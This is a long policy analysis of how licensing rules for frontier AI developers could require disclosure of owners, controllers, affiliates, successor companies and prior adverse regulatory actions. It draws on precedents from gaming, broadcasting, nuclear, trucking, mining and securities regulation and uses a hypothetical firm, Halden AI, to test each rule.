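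Casino regulators use several ownership thresholds at once. In Nevada, a person who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a listed casino company must notify the state. Anyone with more than 10%, "individually or in association with others", must apply for a finding of suitability, which means the state investigates them (Justia, *2025 Nevada Revised Statutes*, 2025). The state can also investigate a smaller holder if it sees a reason to.

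Institutional investors such as pension funds can get a waiver if they hold shares only for investment. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Adopted Amendments to Regulation 16* (2010) raised the ceiling for these waivers from 15% to 25% of the votes. Private casino companies face stricter rules. Under the 2011 amendments, even a shareholder with 5% or less had to register and accept the regulator's jurisdiction in writing. If a similar rule applied to a frontier developer that pays its staff partly in shares, thousands of people with no influence over the company could have to register.

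Nevada's approach of treating the reporting of owners separately from their investigation would suit frontier developers better than its rule for small private shareholders. Listing owners above a low threshold takes little work, because a company already knows who its large shareholders are. Investigating someone's finances and history takes far more, so a regulator can reserve it for larger holders and keep the power to investigate anyone else it has concerns about.

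The exemptions in an ownership disclosure rule need as much care as its percentage thresholds. Under the FCC's ownership rules, minority stakes generally do not count if one shareholder has a majority of the votes, on the reasoning that nobody else can win a vote. But the commission conceded in *Promoting Diversification of Ownership in the Broadcasting Services* that the stakes this leaves out can be "quite substantial--nearly 50%", and proposed that stations report them anyway. At Halden AI, the same exemption would leave out Fund A, its manager and the chipmaker.

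### Former owners and gradual changes

If applicants must list only their current owners, an owner can avoid disclosure by selling before the form is due. Someone with a bad record could transfer a 15% stake to a friend a week before filing, and the list would still be accurate. New York's five-year look-back would reveal that transfer, but only while the developer remained privately held.

Ownership can also change without any single large sale. In an example from the FCC's instructions for Form 323, five shareholders each own 20% of a broadcaster, and three of them sell to three new investors at different times. The commission treats control as transferred once the shareholders who held the stock when the company first got its licence have given up at least half of it. It also finds a transfer of control when minority shareholders who together hold 50% or more put their shares into a trust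 that votes them as a block.

This test would suit frontier developers well because they raise money so often. After several funding rounds, most of a developer's equity could belong to people who were not shareholders when it first filed, even if none of them had reached 5%. New York requires a new statement after a "material change to the information reported", but the developer might argue that no reported information had changed. A rule that compared current shareholders with those at the last full filing would remove that argument.

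### Foreign owners

In nuclear licensing, foreign ownership matters more than any other fact about ownership. Under 10 CFR 50.33, a corporate applicant has long had to give the citizenship of its directors and principal officers and state whether a foreign person, company or government owns, controls or dominates it. If one does, the Atomic Energy Act has traditionally barred the licence, and 10 CFR 50.38 applies that bar.

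The bar does not depend on a fixed percentage. The law firm Pillsbury describes a draft review plan that treated the percentage as one factor and could have accepted a foreign majority owner if the applicant neutralised that owner's control, for example by reserving security decisions for a board committee of US citizens. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never adopted the draft, and The Breakthrough Institute's *Allowing Foreign Ownership of Nuclear Generation Is a Net Positive*, which favours foreign investment, calls the bar nearly absolute in practice for majority owners.

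Congress relaxed the restriction on foreign ownership, control or domination of US nuclear facilities in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) exempts the governments, companies and citizens of India and of 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The exemption covers reactors but not production facilities, and it excludes Turkey, whose defence procurement agency was under US sanctions when the act became law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the change would take effect on 7 July 2026.

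For the exemption to apply, the NRC must still find that licensing the particular applicant would not endanger national security or public health and safety. It checks sanctions lists as part of that review and can ask for more information case by case. In effect, Congress replaced a nearly complete bar with a presumption that depends on the owner's country, followed by an individual check.

If Halden AI ran reactors and Norway owned the fund behind it, the NRC could grant a licence after making that finding, but the old bar would still apply if the owner were the United Arab Emirates, which is outside the OECD. The exemption for companies depends on where they are incorporated, so Halden Holdings might incorporate in Luxembourg and present itself as an exempt owner. The NRC would have to look beyond the place of incorporation to see that a state outside the list controlled the company.

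Sovereign funds from the Gulf have bought minority stakes in leading American AI developers, including MGX of Abu Dhabi in OpenAI and the Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic. A ban modelled on the nuclear one would probably not affect a small stake, which falls far short of domination. But § 1428 does not require disclosure of an owner's nationality or government backing. A federal committee, CFIUS, can review some foreign investments in American companies and recommend that the president block them. Its files are confidential, so a state regulator would do better to ask the developer directly.

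### Control without equity

Some people who control frontier developers own little or no equity in them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new for-profit company and Microsoft about 27%. Later share issues have probably reduced both percentages. The foundation could also appoint and remove the for-profit's directors, which gave it much more control than Microsoft, but a list of owners by percentage would rank Microsoft first.

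Tracing ownership also stops at a non-profit parent, because it has no shareholders. A regulator that asks only about owners will learn the non-profit's name but not who runs it. A useful form would ask who its directors are, who chose them and who can remove them.

In 2023 Anthropic described a different arrangement, in which its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. If § 1428 measures an "interest" by economic value, Anthropic might not have to list the trust, even though the trust would choose most of its board. A regulator needs to know the terms and the trustees to judge whether a trust set up to put safety ahead of profit is a reassuring controller.

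Suppliers are harder to assess. As part of its restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A large purchase contract does not by itself give the seller control, and a customer that big also has bargaining power. The seller's influence depends on terms that a list of shareholders does not show, such as whether the seller can suspend service, forbid the use of other clouds, veto a sale of the developer or demand access to new models.

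Other industries have ways of dealing with such influence. Under the FCC's "equity/debt plus" rule, a broadcaster must report an investor that both holds combined equity and loans exceeding 33% of the station's assets and supplies more than 15% of its weekly programming. The same reasoning applies well to AI, with computing in place of programming. Halden AI would have to report its chipmaker, despite the chipmaker's stake of only 4%, if the chipmaker also supplied much of its computing and lent it enough money to pass the 33% threshold.

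Under the Federal Reserve's 2020 rule, an investor with between 5% and 10% of a class of a bank's voting shares is presumed to control the bank if its dealings with the bank account for at least 10% of the bank's annual revenue or expenses. For investors with larger shareholdings, a smaller amount of business is enough. Computing is such a large part of a frontier developer's costs that a main cloud supplier with a 5% voting stake would often meet a similar test. Halden AI's chipmaker would not, because it has less than 5% of the votes.

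Nevada relies more on discretion. *NRS 463.530* (Public.Law), which covers casino companies that are not publicly traded, lets the state require individual lenders, other creditors, underwriters and agents to apply for licences when it thinks the public interest calls for this. For listed companies, the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 16, Publicly Traded Corporations and Public Offerings of Securities* (2026) includes a procedure for people who intend to influence a company's affairs materially. This discretion would help a regulator facing an unusual contract, but a supplier could not be sure in advance whether it would have to apply.

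A form for frontier developers could combine the FCC's approach with a direct question about contracts. The developer would identify anyone outside the company who can appoint directors, veto major decisions, cut off a large share of its computing or obtain its model weights. It would attach the relevant clauses, not the full contracts. A company that can halt a developer's training runs has more power over the developer than most 5% shareholders do, which is a reason to require these clauses even though suppliers would object to revealing them, as they might reasonably do for an ordinary business.

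### Why the federal ownership register is little help

The United States nearly had a government register of beneficial owners, against which a regulator might have checked a developer's answers. The *Corporate Transparency Act*, which became law in January 2021, required many companies to report the individuals who owned at least 25% of them or exercised "substantial control". The Act also describes the problem with asking for only one level of ownership. Money launderers stack companies inside one another, so each name an investigator obtains belongs to yet another company.

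The register would never have covered most frontier developers directly, because the act exempted listed companies, tax-exempt bodies and firms with a US office, more than 20 full-time US employees and over $5 million in annual receipts. But a shell company above a developer, such as Halden Holdings if it had no staff, would have had to report. Halden Holdings would have had to name the state fund that controls it, since the act covered control as well as ownership, even though the fund's 24% of Halden AI is just below the 25% ownership threshold.

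In March 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. It made the exemption permanent in August 2026, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), which describes the old requirement as a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, 2026) puts the number of companies that must still report at about 20,000, down from roughly 32 million. These are foreign companies registered to do business in a US state, and they do not have to name their American owners.

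If Halden Holdings were a Delaware company, it would not have to report anything to the federal register, even if a foreign state controlled it. A foreign parent could also avoid reporting by doing its American business through a US subsidiary, as the states challenging the rule argue (Land Line, *BOI reporting*, 2026).

FinCEN also plans to delete the information that Americans and domestic companies have already filed, with a deadline of February 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemptions and stop the deletion. The exemptions remain in force while the case continues, and it is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026).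 If the states win, the duty to report could return, but the old exemptions for large companies would also return.

State company records are a poor substitute because many list officers, directors or managers, who may not be the real owners, as GAO found in *Corporate Transparency* (2026). GAO, which audits for Congress, recommended that the Treasury look for ways to close the gap, but the Treasury disagreed. New York has its own LLC Transparency Act, but it took effect with a narrower scope than lawmakers first intended (Pillsbury, 2026) and, judging by its name, covers only limited liability companies. Banks still ask many business customers for their beneficial owners when they open an account, but each bank keeps the answers in its own files rather than in a register that DIGIT could search.

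The regulator therefore has to get the whole chain of ownership and control from the applicant. Halden AI would have to provide a chart that runs from the developer through Halden Holdings to the state fund and the officials who direct it, showing both equity and votes at each step. Halden Holdings and the fund would each have to confirm their own part, because Halden AI may not know who owns or controls its shareholders.

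## Affiliated businesses and successor companies

A company that loses its permission to operate usually still has its equipment, customers and staff. Its owners can transfer these to a new company and apply again under a name with no record. They can also keep the old company and give the forbidden work to a sister company under the same parent. A regulator that has information only about the applicant and its owners may miss both moves, because the bad record belongs to a different company.

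Many application forms ask about affiliates, such as parent and sister companies, and about predecessors. When a company loses its licence and another company carries on its business, the first is the predecessor and the second is the successor. A question about current affiliates misses a predecessor that has already dissolved, so a form has to ask about past links too.

### Chameleon carriers

In August 2008, a bus crash in Sherman, Texas, killed 17 passengers. Two months earlier, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the operator to stop running buses, but it kept running them under a new identity. Regulators call such companies chameleon carriers. According to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a banned operator could at that time apply online with its old name, address and phone number, and the FMCSA had no procedure for spotting such applications. In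 an earlier investigation, GAO identified 20 bus companies as likely reincarnations of banned ones. One in California worked from a shop with the banned company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

In July 2012 Congress required for-hire trucking applicants to disclose any common ownership, management, control or family relationship with another carrier in the previous three years. Applicants must also state whether that carrier's registration has ever been suspended or revoked. Family ties matter because a banned owner can put the new company in a spouse's name.

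The FMCSA checks applicants' answers because an applicant that means to deceive can answer no. In the vetting programme it set up immediately after the Sherman crash, software first compared applications with the records of poorly performing carriers. A team then looked at websites and state company filings, consulted the agency's local offices and asked the applicant to explain any match. If the applicant did not reply, or its reply confirmed the suspicion, the agency rejected the application.

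Between August 2008 and May 2011 the agency vetted 5,777 bus companies and household movers. It approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, some of them only because they had not answered its questions. Another 594 withdrew. The remaining 527 were movers that switched to freight applications, which the agency did not vet. Officials suspected that some had switched to avoid scrutiny. Frontier developers would have a similar incentive if a law required close scrutiny of one legal form or type of model and hardly any of another.

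At the time, the FMCSA could vet only for-hire carriers, which needed its permission to operate. A company that hauled its own goods, such as a retail chain, just had to register and could start driving once it received a number. DIGIT is in much the same position when a new developer files a disclosure statement, even if that developer closely resembles one in serious trouble elsewhere. The power to refuse an applicant also affects who has to prove a link between companies. The FMCSA can make an applicant explain itself before granting permission, but afterwards the agency must gather evidence and prove the link.

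### GAO's matching test

GAO wanted to show that the agency could pick out suspects from all new applicants, about 66,000 in 2010, without investigating each one. It compared the carriers that applied between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier that had registered since 1974, and scored each pair on seven items:

Match score = (company name × officer's name) + 2 × social security number + 2 × employer tax number + 2 × Dun & Bradstreet number + phone number + 0.5 × address

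Each item counts as 1 if the two carriers match and 0 if they do not. The Dun & Bradstreet number identifies a business location. GAO multiplied the scores for company name and officer name because neither match means much alone. More than three million pairs of carriers shared a company name. An address counts for half a point because over ten million pairs shared one, whereas only 201 pairs shared a social security number. A new carrier with the same name, officer and phone number as an old one scores (1 × 1) + 1 = 2, which is above GAO's threshold of 1.5.

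The older carrier also had to have a motive for changing its identity. GAO counted a bankruptcy, a severe crash, a fine, a failed safety rating or an order to stop operating as a motive if it happened before the new carrier registered.

To check that the matches were more than coincidence, GAO compared old carriers with and without a motive. At the 1.5 threshold, 1,198 of the 207,146 carriers with a motive (0.58%) matched a new applicant in 2009, compared with 2,064 of the 910,160 without one (0.23%). At the lower rate, the carriers with a motive would have had about 470 matches. So even if troubled carriers reorganise for innocent reasons only as often as others do, roughly two in five of the matches with a motive were innocent.

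Over the six years, 5,640 applicants met both criteria, about 1.7% of the total. Of these, 996 (18%) later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 18,838 (6%) of the other 320,597. Crashes involving the suspected carriers killed 217 people.

GAO did not investigate the carriers it flagged, so nobody knows how many really were chameleons. It also compared raw crash rates. An experienced operator with a new name may run more trucks from the start than a genuine beginner, which would account for some of the difference. Suspected chameleons made up only 5% of the new carriers that had severe crashes. A high score therefore justifies investigating an applicant, but is weak grounds for refusing a licence.

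The FMCSA began testing GAO's method in 2013 and extended its vetting to all new carriers in February 2016, according to GAO. Yet when the Transportation Department launched a new registration system, Motus, in May 2026, it said that fraudsters had been able to register with only an email address, a name and a physical address, as Blaze Media's *Fraudulent trucking carriers just ran out of road with new registration system* (2026) reports. Motus requires a government identity document and a facial scan, according to Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026). The scan helps to confirm that the applicant is a real person, but not whether he is acting for a banned relative.

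An AI regulator would have far fewer applicants than FMCSA, so it would not need a formula to choose which to examine. Six FMCSA specialists vetted an average of 175 carriers a month, more than the number of organisations that train frontier models. GAO's seven items would also be easy for a frontier developer to change. With billions of dollars, it could get a new office, tax number and chief executive, but it would find it harder to replace its model weights, research staff and computing contracts.

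Applicants should therefore have to name every earlier model from which theirs derives, and who trained it. This would be more useful than comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the weights. A matching hash would identify an exact copy of a banned developer's model, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so a brief extra training run would defeat the check.

### Proving that the new company is the old one

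A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on its liabilities. GAO lists four exceptions that most states recognise: the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the sale amounts to a merger, the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller, or the parties arranged the sale fraudulently to escape liability.

States apply these rules differently. Florida requires the same officers, directors and shareholders to be involved in both companies, so a carrier can make the case against it harder to prove by naming a relative as the new officer. New York officials told GAO that they had difficulty if the two carriers had operated at the same time, even briefly. Texas holds a buyer responsible only for liabilities it has expressly accepted.

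The federal "substantial continuity" test weighs eight factors, including whether the new company has the same employees, supervisors, premises, products and assets. An FMCSA decision in 2010 left it unclear whether the agency should use this test or state law, so the agency's lawyers prepared for both. Officials in its southern region said cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months. The agency adopted its own test in April 2012, in 49 CFR 386.73. Its factors include shared owners, vehicles, drivers, insurance and customers, and what the new company paid for the old one's assets.

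New York's § 1428 covers people who owned a developer's "predecessors" but does not define the word. Suppose a future regulator revokes Halden AI's licence, and its engineers start Norvik Labs, which buys the weights and rents the same computers. Norvik has different shareholders, so under Florida's approach it would probably not be a continuation of Halden AI. Under something like the FMCSA's test, the shared staff, weights and customers could be enough to make it one. New York's case law, as officials described it to GAO, also suggests that a developer could easily avoid being treated as a successor by keeping the old company running until the new one has opened. An AI statute should include its own test for successors, so that the outcome does not depend on a developer's state of incorporation.

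### The permit block in coal mining

Section 510(c) of the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 prohibits a new permit for any applicant who owns or controls a mining operation with uncorrected violations anywhere in the United States, according to *Applicant/Violator System (AVS)*, from the federal Office of Surface Mining Reclamation and Enforcement (OSMRE). An affiliate's uncorrected violations therefore bar the applicant automatically, and the regulator does not have to judge the applicant's character. The applicant can usually become eligible again by correcting the violation or showing that work to correct it is under way. This gives a mining company that wants to expand a financial reason to repair the damage it has done.

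The applicant first describes its corporate structure. The Act also requires it to list every name under which it or a principal shareholder has run a surface mine in the United States in the past five years. New York's AI filing requires only the names a developer uses now.

The regulator then searches the Applicant/Violator System, a national database of applicants, permit holders, operators and uncorrected violations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review of applicant and operator information* (2000) requires the regulator to review who controls whom, using the application, the database and any other available information, before deciding whether the applicant is eligible. A rule from OSMRE (1989) required applicants to update their answers immediately before the permit was issued, so that a company would have to disclose any violator it had acquired while waiting.

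The database needs constant maintenance. OSMRE has issued separate guidance on corporate family trees, duplicate entries and challenges by people who deny that they control a company. An AI register would be much smaller, but it would still need a way to correct a false link, particularly if a developer could lose its licence because of one.

OSM's 1988 rule allowed a mining permit to be blocked for violations by anyone who owned or controlled the applicant, or by other companies under the same owner. The National Mining Association, a trade group, challenged the rule. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act allows a block only for violations by the applicant or by entities it owns or controls, according to OSM's *Ownership and Control; Permit Application Process; Improvidently Issued Permits*. The court identified no other specific defect, but it struck down three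 sets of rules entirely because they all depended on the same idea, according to OSM's *Application and Permit Information Requirements* (2000).

In a second National Mining Association case, in 1999, the court let regulators trace control down through layers of subsidiaries but restricted their use of links and violations from before the 1988 rule. OSM rewrote its rules in 2000 and revised its definitions of ownership and control again in 2007. *OSM Rules Weakening Permit Blocks for Outlaw Mining Companies Is Opposed*, from the advocacy group Citizens Coal Council, opposes the later proposals.

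Since 1997, a parent company that applies for a mining permit in its own name can be refused because of its subsidiary's violation, but a new sister company with no violations can get one. A mining group can therefore put each mine in a separate company so that a violation at one doesn't block the permit for the next.

Section 507(b)(5) of the Act requires an applicant to state whether any affiliate, including a company under common control with it, has had a mining permit suspended or revoked in the past five years. The Act's grounds for refusing a permit are narrower, so a regulator can learn about a sister company's record without being able to refuse a permit because of it. Anyone drafting an AI licence needs to specify both which affiliates an applicant must disclose and which of their failures can justify a refusal, because a court might not infer a power to refuse from a duty to disclose.

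### Halden Cloud

Suppose Halden Holdings controls both Halden AI and Halden Cloud, which rents computers to AI developers. Two years ago a regulator revoked Halden Cloud's licence after the company let an intruder copy a customer's model weights. Halden AI is now applying for its own licence.

New York already has a disclosure requirement that would identify Halden Cloud if it were applied to AI developers. Since 2015 the state's Department of Financial Services has licensed businesses that store or exchange virtual currency. Under 23 NYCRR 200.4, an applicant must list all its affiliates and submit an organisation chart showing how they are related. DIGIT is part of the same department, so it could adapt this requirement instead of writing a new one.

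| Filing, or an AI form with the same questions | Names Halden Cloud? | Reveals the revocation? |
|---|---|---|
| New York § 1428 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act § 4(k), July 2026 print | No | No |
| New York A3356 | No | No |
| Virtual-currency licence, affiliate list | Yes | No |
| Trucking application | Yes | Yes |
| Surface mining application | Yes | Yes, if within five years |

Each of the three AI filings could give the regulator Halden Holdings' name, and an official could choose to research its other businesses. That might work for a famous owner, but the official might find nothing on an obscure holding company with subsidiaries in several countries.

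The regulator would see Halden Cloud on the organisation chart. If the regulator had revoked Halden Cloud's licence itself, staff would find the revocation in their own files, but they might not know about a decision in another state or country. The trucking and mining questions avoid this problem by requiring the applicant to report what happened to the affiliate.

Halden Cloud's record may be only weak evidence about Halden AI. The theft is strong evidence about how safe Halden AI's weights are if the same security chief works for both companies or the weights are kept on Halden Cloud's machines, but much weaker evidence if the companies share only a shareholder. An automatic block modelled on the 1988 mining rule would bar Halden AI in both cases, while the present mining rule would bar it in neither because Halden AI does not own or control Halden Cloud. A better rule would require disclosure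 in both cases and let the regulator refuse a licence if the companies share the people or systems that failed.

### Who counts as an affiliate in the AI laws

New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both count affiliates towards a developer's size, so a gap in the definition of an affiliate could leave a large group of companies outside the law. The U.S. House of Representatives print has such a gap, because it covers only control "through an intermediary", which leaves out direct control.

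Suppose Halden AI earned $30 million over 36 months and a direct subsidiary, Halden Apps, earned $40 million. Their combined revenue exceeds the bill's $50 million threshold. But there is no intermediary between them, so on a literal reading Halden Apps is not an affiliate and its revenue does not count. If Halden AI placed an empty company between itself and Halden Apps, the revenue would count. On the same reading, the foreign state's fund would be an affiliate of Halden AI, because it acts through Halden Holdings, but Halden Holdings would not. Halden Cloud probably would be one, because the fund controls both Halden Cloud and Halden AI through Halden Holdings.

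The drafters probably did not intend to leave out direct control. Federal securities rules use almost the same definition but cover control exercised "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the bill seems to have dropped "directly". A court might read the missing word into the bill. The regulator could also argue that a subsidiary's sales count towards the parent's own gross revenue, as they usually do in consolidated accounts. Adding "directly" to the definition would make both arguments unnecessary.

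New York does not have this gap. The New York State Legislature defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This clearly covers Halden Apps. But like the federal bill, the law does not define control, so two developers could treat the same 40% shareholder differently.

Sister companies might also try to divide a training run. Suppose Halden AI uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a sister company then adds 5 × 10^25. Training the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which makes it a frontier model under New York law. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person" has used, and each company could say that it used fewer than 10^26 operations.

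New York handles this well because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so it could treat the two sister companies as one developer. The FRONTIER Act's definitions have no such phrase, so its regulator would have to argue that whichever company finishes the model has trained it using all 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

### Which relationships a frontier form should cover

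A complete list of affiliates could be too long to be useful. The foreign state that controls Halden AI may also control an airline, an oil company and hundreds of other businesses, all of which would be under common control with the developer. If an investment fund controls a laboratory, the list would include the fund's whole portfolio.

Broad questions also draw "yes" answers from many honest applicants. Florida Highway Patrol officers told GAO that a question about affiliation with other carriers was not useful, because company officers often have legitimate professional ties to one another. Pennsylvania officials worried that an auditor might mistake an ordinary truck lease for a sign of a chameleon carrier. The FMCSA later gave its auditors instructions on what to do after a "yes" and which documents to collect. An AI regulator would need to write such instructions before sending out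 the form.

The application form for frontier developers could limit the list of affiliates by activity. The applicant would provide a chart of everyone who controls it and name only the affiliates that train or deploy models, supply it with computing power, hold its model weights or employ its researchers. A separate question would cover any affiliate, whatever its business, that had lost a permission for reasons of security, safety or dishonesty. An affiliated oil company, for example, would be named only if it had lost a licence for a reason such as falsifying safety tests.

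The application form should have a separate question about joint ventures. If Halden AI and a chipmaker each own half of a company that trains models, perhaps neither controls it, and a definition of affiliates based on control would then leave it out. New York's law counts a joint venture as a person, but treats it as an affiliate only if the developer controls it or the same person controls both. The question should cover any venture that trains models with the applicant's staff, weights or computers, whatever share the applicant owns.

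Computing suppliers are usually independent businesses, and a large developer may use dozens. The regulator needs the names of those that could copy the weights or that supply a large share of the computing for training. Developers can leave out others, such as an office software provider. The regulator also needs the names of companies that receive model weights, such as cloud platforms that host a model for their own customers. If a developer has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot list the recipients, so the form should ask for the date and place of publication instead.

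Acquired laboratories should stay on the list for at least five years, along with their former names. A developer can also absorb a laboratory without buying it. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff, including two of its founders, and paid to license its models. Inflection continued as a separate company, so it would not count as an affiliate under a control test. The form should therefore include any deal in which the applicant took over most of a laboratory's research team or acquired rights to its models.

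In 2026, SpaceX, which had already absorbed the developer xAI, bought Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers. If SpaceX's AI business had a current disclosure statement under § 1428 and Cursor had not trained a frontier model, the business would have to update its statement only if the purchase gave it a new office in New York. The purchase would not change the developer's owners or its three contacts, and probably not its trading names.

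In August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models because of Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. Cursor's software works with its customers' source code, so a regulator might want to know whether SpaceX could train models on that code. If Cursor had trained a frontier model, it would probably have to file its own statement, because SpaceX's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold.

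An unrestricted affiliate list would include Cursor, but also other companies that Elon Musk controls, probably including his tunnelling business, The Boring Company. A list limited by activity would include Cursor once it deployed SpaceX's models or shared researchers with SpaceX, and would leave out The Boring Company unless that company had lost a relevant permission.

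## Prior denials, revocations and other adverse actions

Most licence forms include a question about other authorities' decisions on the applicant. The answers give the regulator evidence for little effort, because another authority has already investigated. How much the regulator learns depends on the question's wording, and an applicant with a poor record can often answer truthfully without revealing it.

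Suppose Halden AI is filling in such a form. Last year a foreign regulator refused it permission to deploy a model. Halden AI then applied in a second country, but withdrew two days before the decision, after officials there told it they were about to refuse. Its sister company, Halden Cloud, is appealing against the revocation of its own licence. Halden AI also chose to shelve a finished model because its staff thought it unsafe to release.

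Halden AI can truthfully answer no to the question "Has the applicant had a licence revoked?" The first country refused it a licence, the second never reached a decision, and the revoked licence belonged to a different company.

### Whose record, and which authorities

Wireless companies use Form 601 to apply to the FCC for licences. Under Item 49 of the 2021 edition, applicants must disclose only the FCC's own decisions to revoke a licence or deny an application, whether those decisions involved the applicant or any other party to the application. The commission already has these decisions on file, so the question mainly saves staff a search and makes the applicant explain itself. A new AI regulator would have no past decisions of its own, so it would learn nothing from the same question for years.

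Doctors, pharmacies and others who handle controlled drugs must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Its form has one question about federal drug registrations and another about state registrations and state professional licences. A suspended nursing licence therefore counts even if the person is now applying as a physician assistant. A further question covers the officers, partners and shareholders of most unlisted companies. But the wording does not clearly include foreign authorities and leaves out sister companies, so Halden AI could probably still answer no.

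Securities firms must answer a much broader question on *Form BD*, their application to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the 2008 edition, Item 11 applies to the applicant and its "control affiliates", which include its senior staff, the companies that control it and any company under common control with it. The item covers decisions by federal and state agencies, industry bodies and foreign financial regulators. If the form referred to AI regulators instead of financial ones, Halden AI would have to report both the refusal abroad and Halden Cloud's revocation.

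Applicants mostly don't have to answer this question about minority investors. An owner with at least 25% of a class of votes is presumed to control the company. Fund A is below that threshold, so Halden AI would have to name it as an owner but could leave out its disciplinary record. An AI regulator might reasonably want that record for every listed owner, at least where an authority has revoked a licence or found dishonesty.

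Item 11 also covers anyone who was "a cause" of another business losing its authorisation. This wording would be useful in AI because a testing contractor would have to answer yes if its falsified results led to a developer losing its licence, even if the contractor had not lost a licence itself.

The EU's rules for crypto companies focus on individuals. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/305* (2025), an applicant must report, for each member of its management body, any refusal, withdrawal, revocation or termination of a licence to carry out any trade, business or profession. The article on the applicant's own details has no matching requirement, so Halden AI might have to report the foreign refusal only if the regulator treated it as part of a director's record.

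Halden AI's lawyers could also read "AI regulator" to exclude a privacy commissioner or a defence ministry, and both have taken action against AI companies. American state regulators share a licensing system, NMLS, for mortgage lenders and other finance companies, and its question for individuals covers any "governmental entity". An AI form should be at least as broad and cover any public authority in any country.

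### Surrenders, withdrawals and settlements

A company facing revocation can often surrender its licence first. The regulator has good reasons to accept, since this avoids a hearing and the company stops the licensed activity at once. But the company then has no revocation to report. The DEA covers this case by also asking about any registration that the applicant has "surrendered (for cause)".

Whether a licence was surrendered "for cause" can be disputed, because people also give up licences when they retire or move. In a 2017 case that the DEA cites, a signed surrender form alone was not enough to prove that a doctor had falsified his application by answering no. In another case, DEA officials relied on such a form as evidence that an applicant knew what he had left out. An AI licence application could avoid these disputes by requiring applicants to list every licence they have given up,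 with the reason. Few developers would have more than one or two to list.

Withdrawn applications are a bigger gap, because the FCC, DEA and SEC questions all omit them. Withdrawals can be common: about a tenth of the bus companies and household movers that the FMCSA vetted after the Sherman crash withdrew their applications, and none of them would have had a refusal to report on a later form.

In the EU's crypto rules, "withdrawal" apparently means a regulator taking back a licence, not an applicant taking back an application. A regulator could still discover a withdrawn application, because the European Commission requires applicants to state whether any authority has assessed a director's reputation and, if so, which authority, when and with what result. If officials in the second country had vetted Halden AI's chief executive before the company withdrew its application, the new regulator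 would learn from the answer which authority to contact.

Asking about withdrawals "in expectation of refusal" would lead to arguments over what the company expected. It would be simpler to require applicants to list all withdrawn applications, with the date of each withdrawal, the date a decision was due and any concerns officials had raised. An applicant that withdrew because its business plan had changed could say so briefly, while Halden AI would have to explain why it withdrew two days before a decision.

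Settlements are harder, because regulators and companies settle so many small matters. On the SEC's form, a consent decree counts as a finding against the firm even if the firm admitted nothing. Letters of caution and other informal resolutions do not count, and neither does a promise to limit an activity unless it forms part of an order. This gives firms a reason to fix small problems quickly, since doing so leaves no permanent mark on their record. An AI form could also leave out ordinary warning letters, but it should include any promise to an authority to stop or limit training or deployment. Several of the best-known interventions against AI services have ended in such promises.

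The form must also specify when a case becomes reportable. Securities firms must report formal proceedings that could lead to a "yes" answer, but not investigations, which may end without action and which the firm may not know about. The EU's crypto rules also require information on pending criminal investigations into directors for matters such as fraud. A reasonable compromise for AI would be to require disclosure of an investigation once the authority has notified the company in writing. Halden Cloud's licence has already been revoked, so it should answer "yes" while its appeal continues and note that the decision isn't final.

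### Look-back periods and explanations

The SEC's form requires a firm to report criminal convictions and most regulatory orders from the past ten years, and any denied, suspended or revoked licence, however old. The NMLS question for companies about court findings covers the past ten years, while the question for individuals about regulators has no time limit.

The starting point of the look-back period matters too. Investment advisers answer similar questions on Form ADV. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Disciplinary History Disclosures* (2005) explains that advisers registered with the SEC could drop an event ten years after its resolution, while those registered with a state had to report some older events. If the regulator revoked Halden Cloud's licence in 2024 and the appeal fails in 2027, a ten-year period that starts at resolution would last until 2037. One that starts at the revocation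 would end in 2034, so a company could use up part of the period by appealing.

Whether applicants must disclose AI-specific decisions from the past ten years or from any time hardly matters yet, because ten years reaches back to 2016, before anyone had trained a modern large language model. The choice matters more for owners and affiliates from older industries. For them, the SEC's approach of setting no time limit for lost licences and a ten-year limit for most other orders seems sensible.

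A "yes" to a question about past adverse actions is of little use without details. In October 2025 the DEA denied an application from a physician assistant in Minnesota who had previously obtained three registrations and renewed one. He did not contest the DEA's account. In applications in 2012 and 2013, he answered no to the question about state licences. Two states had already suspended his nursing licences, and by the second application a third had refused him a physician assistant's licence. The DEA approved both applications.

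In 2016 he answered yes. He used the form's space for an explanation to describe giving up two DEA registrations, but left out seven decisions by state authorities. The DEA approved that application too. When he renewed in 2020, he wrote that there was "nothing new to report", and the agency approved the renewal.

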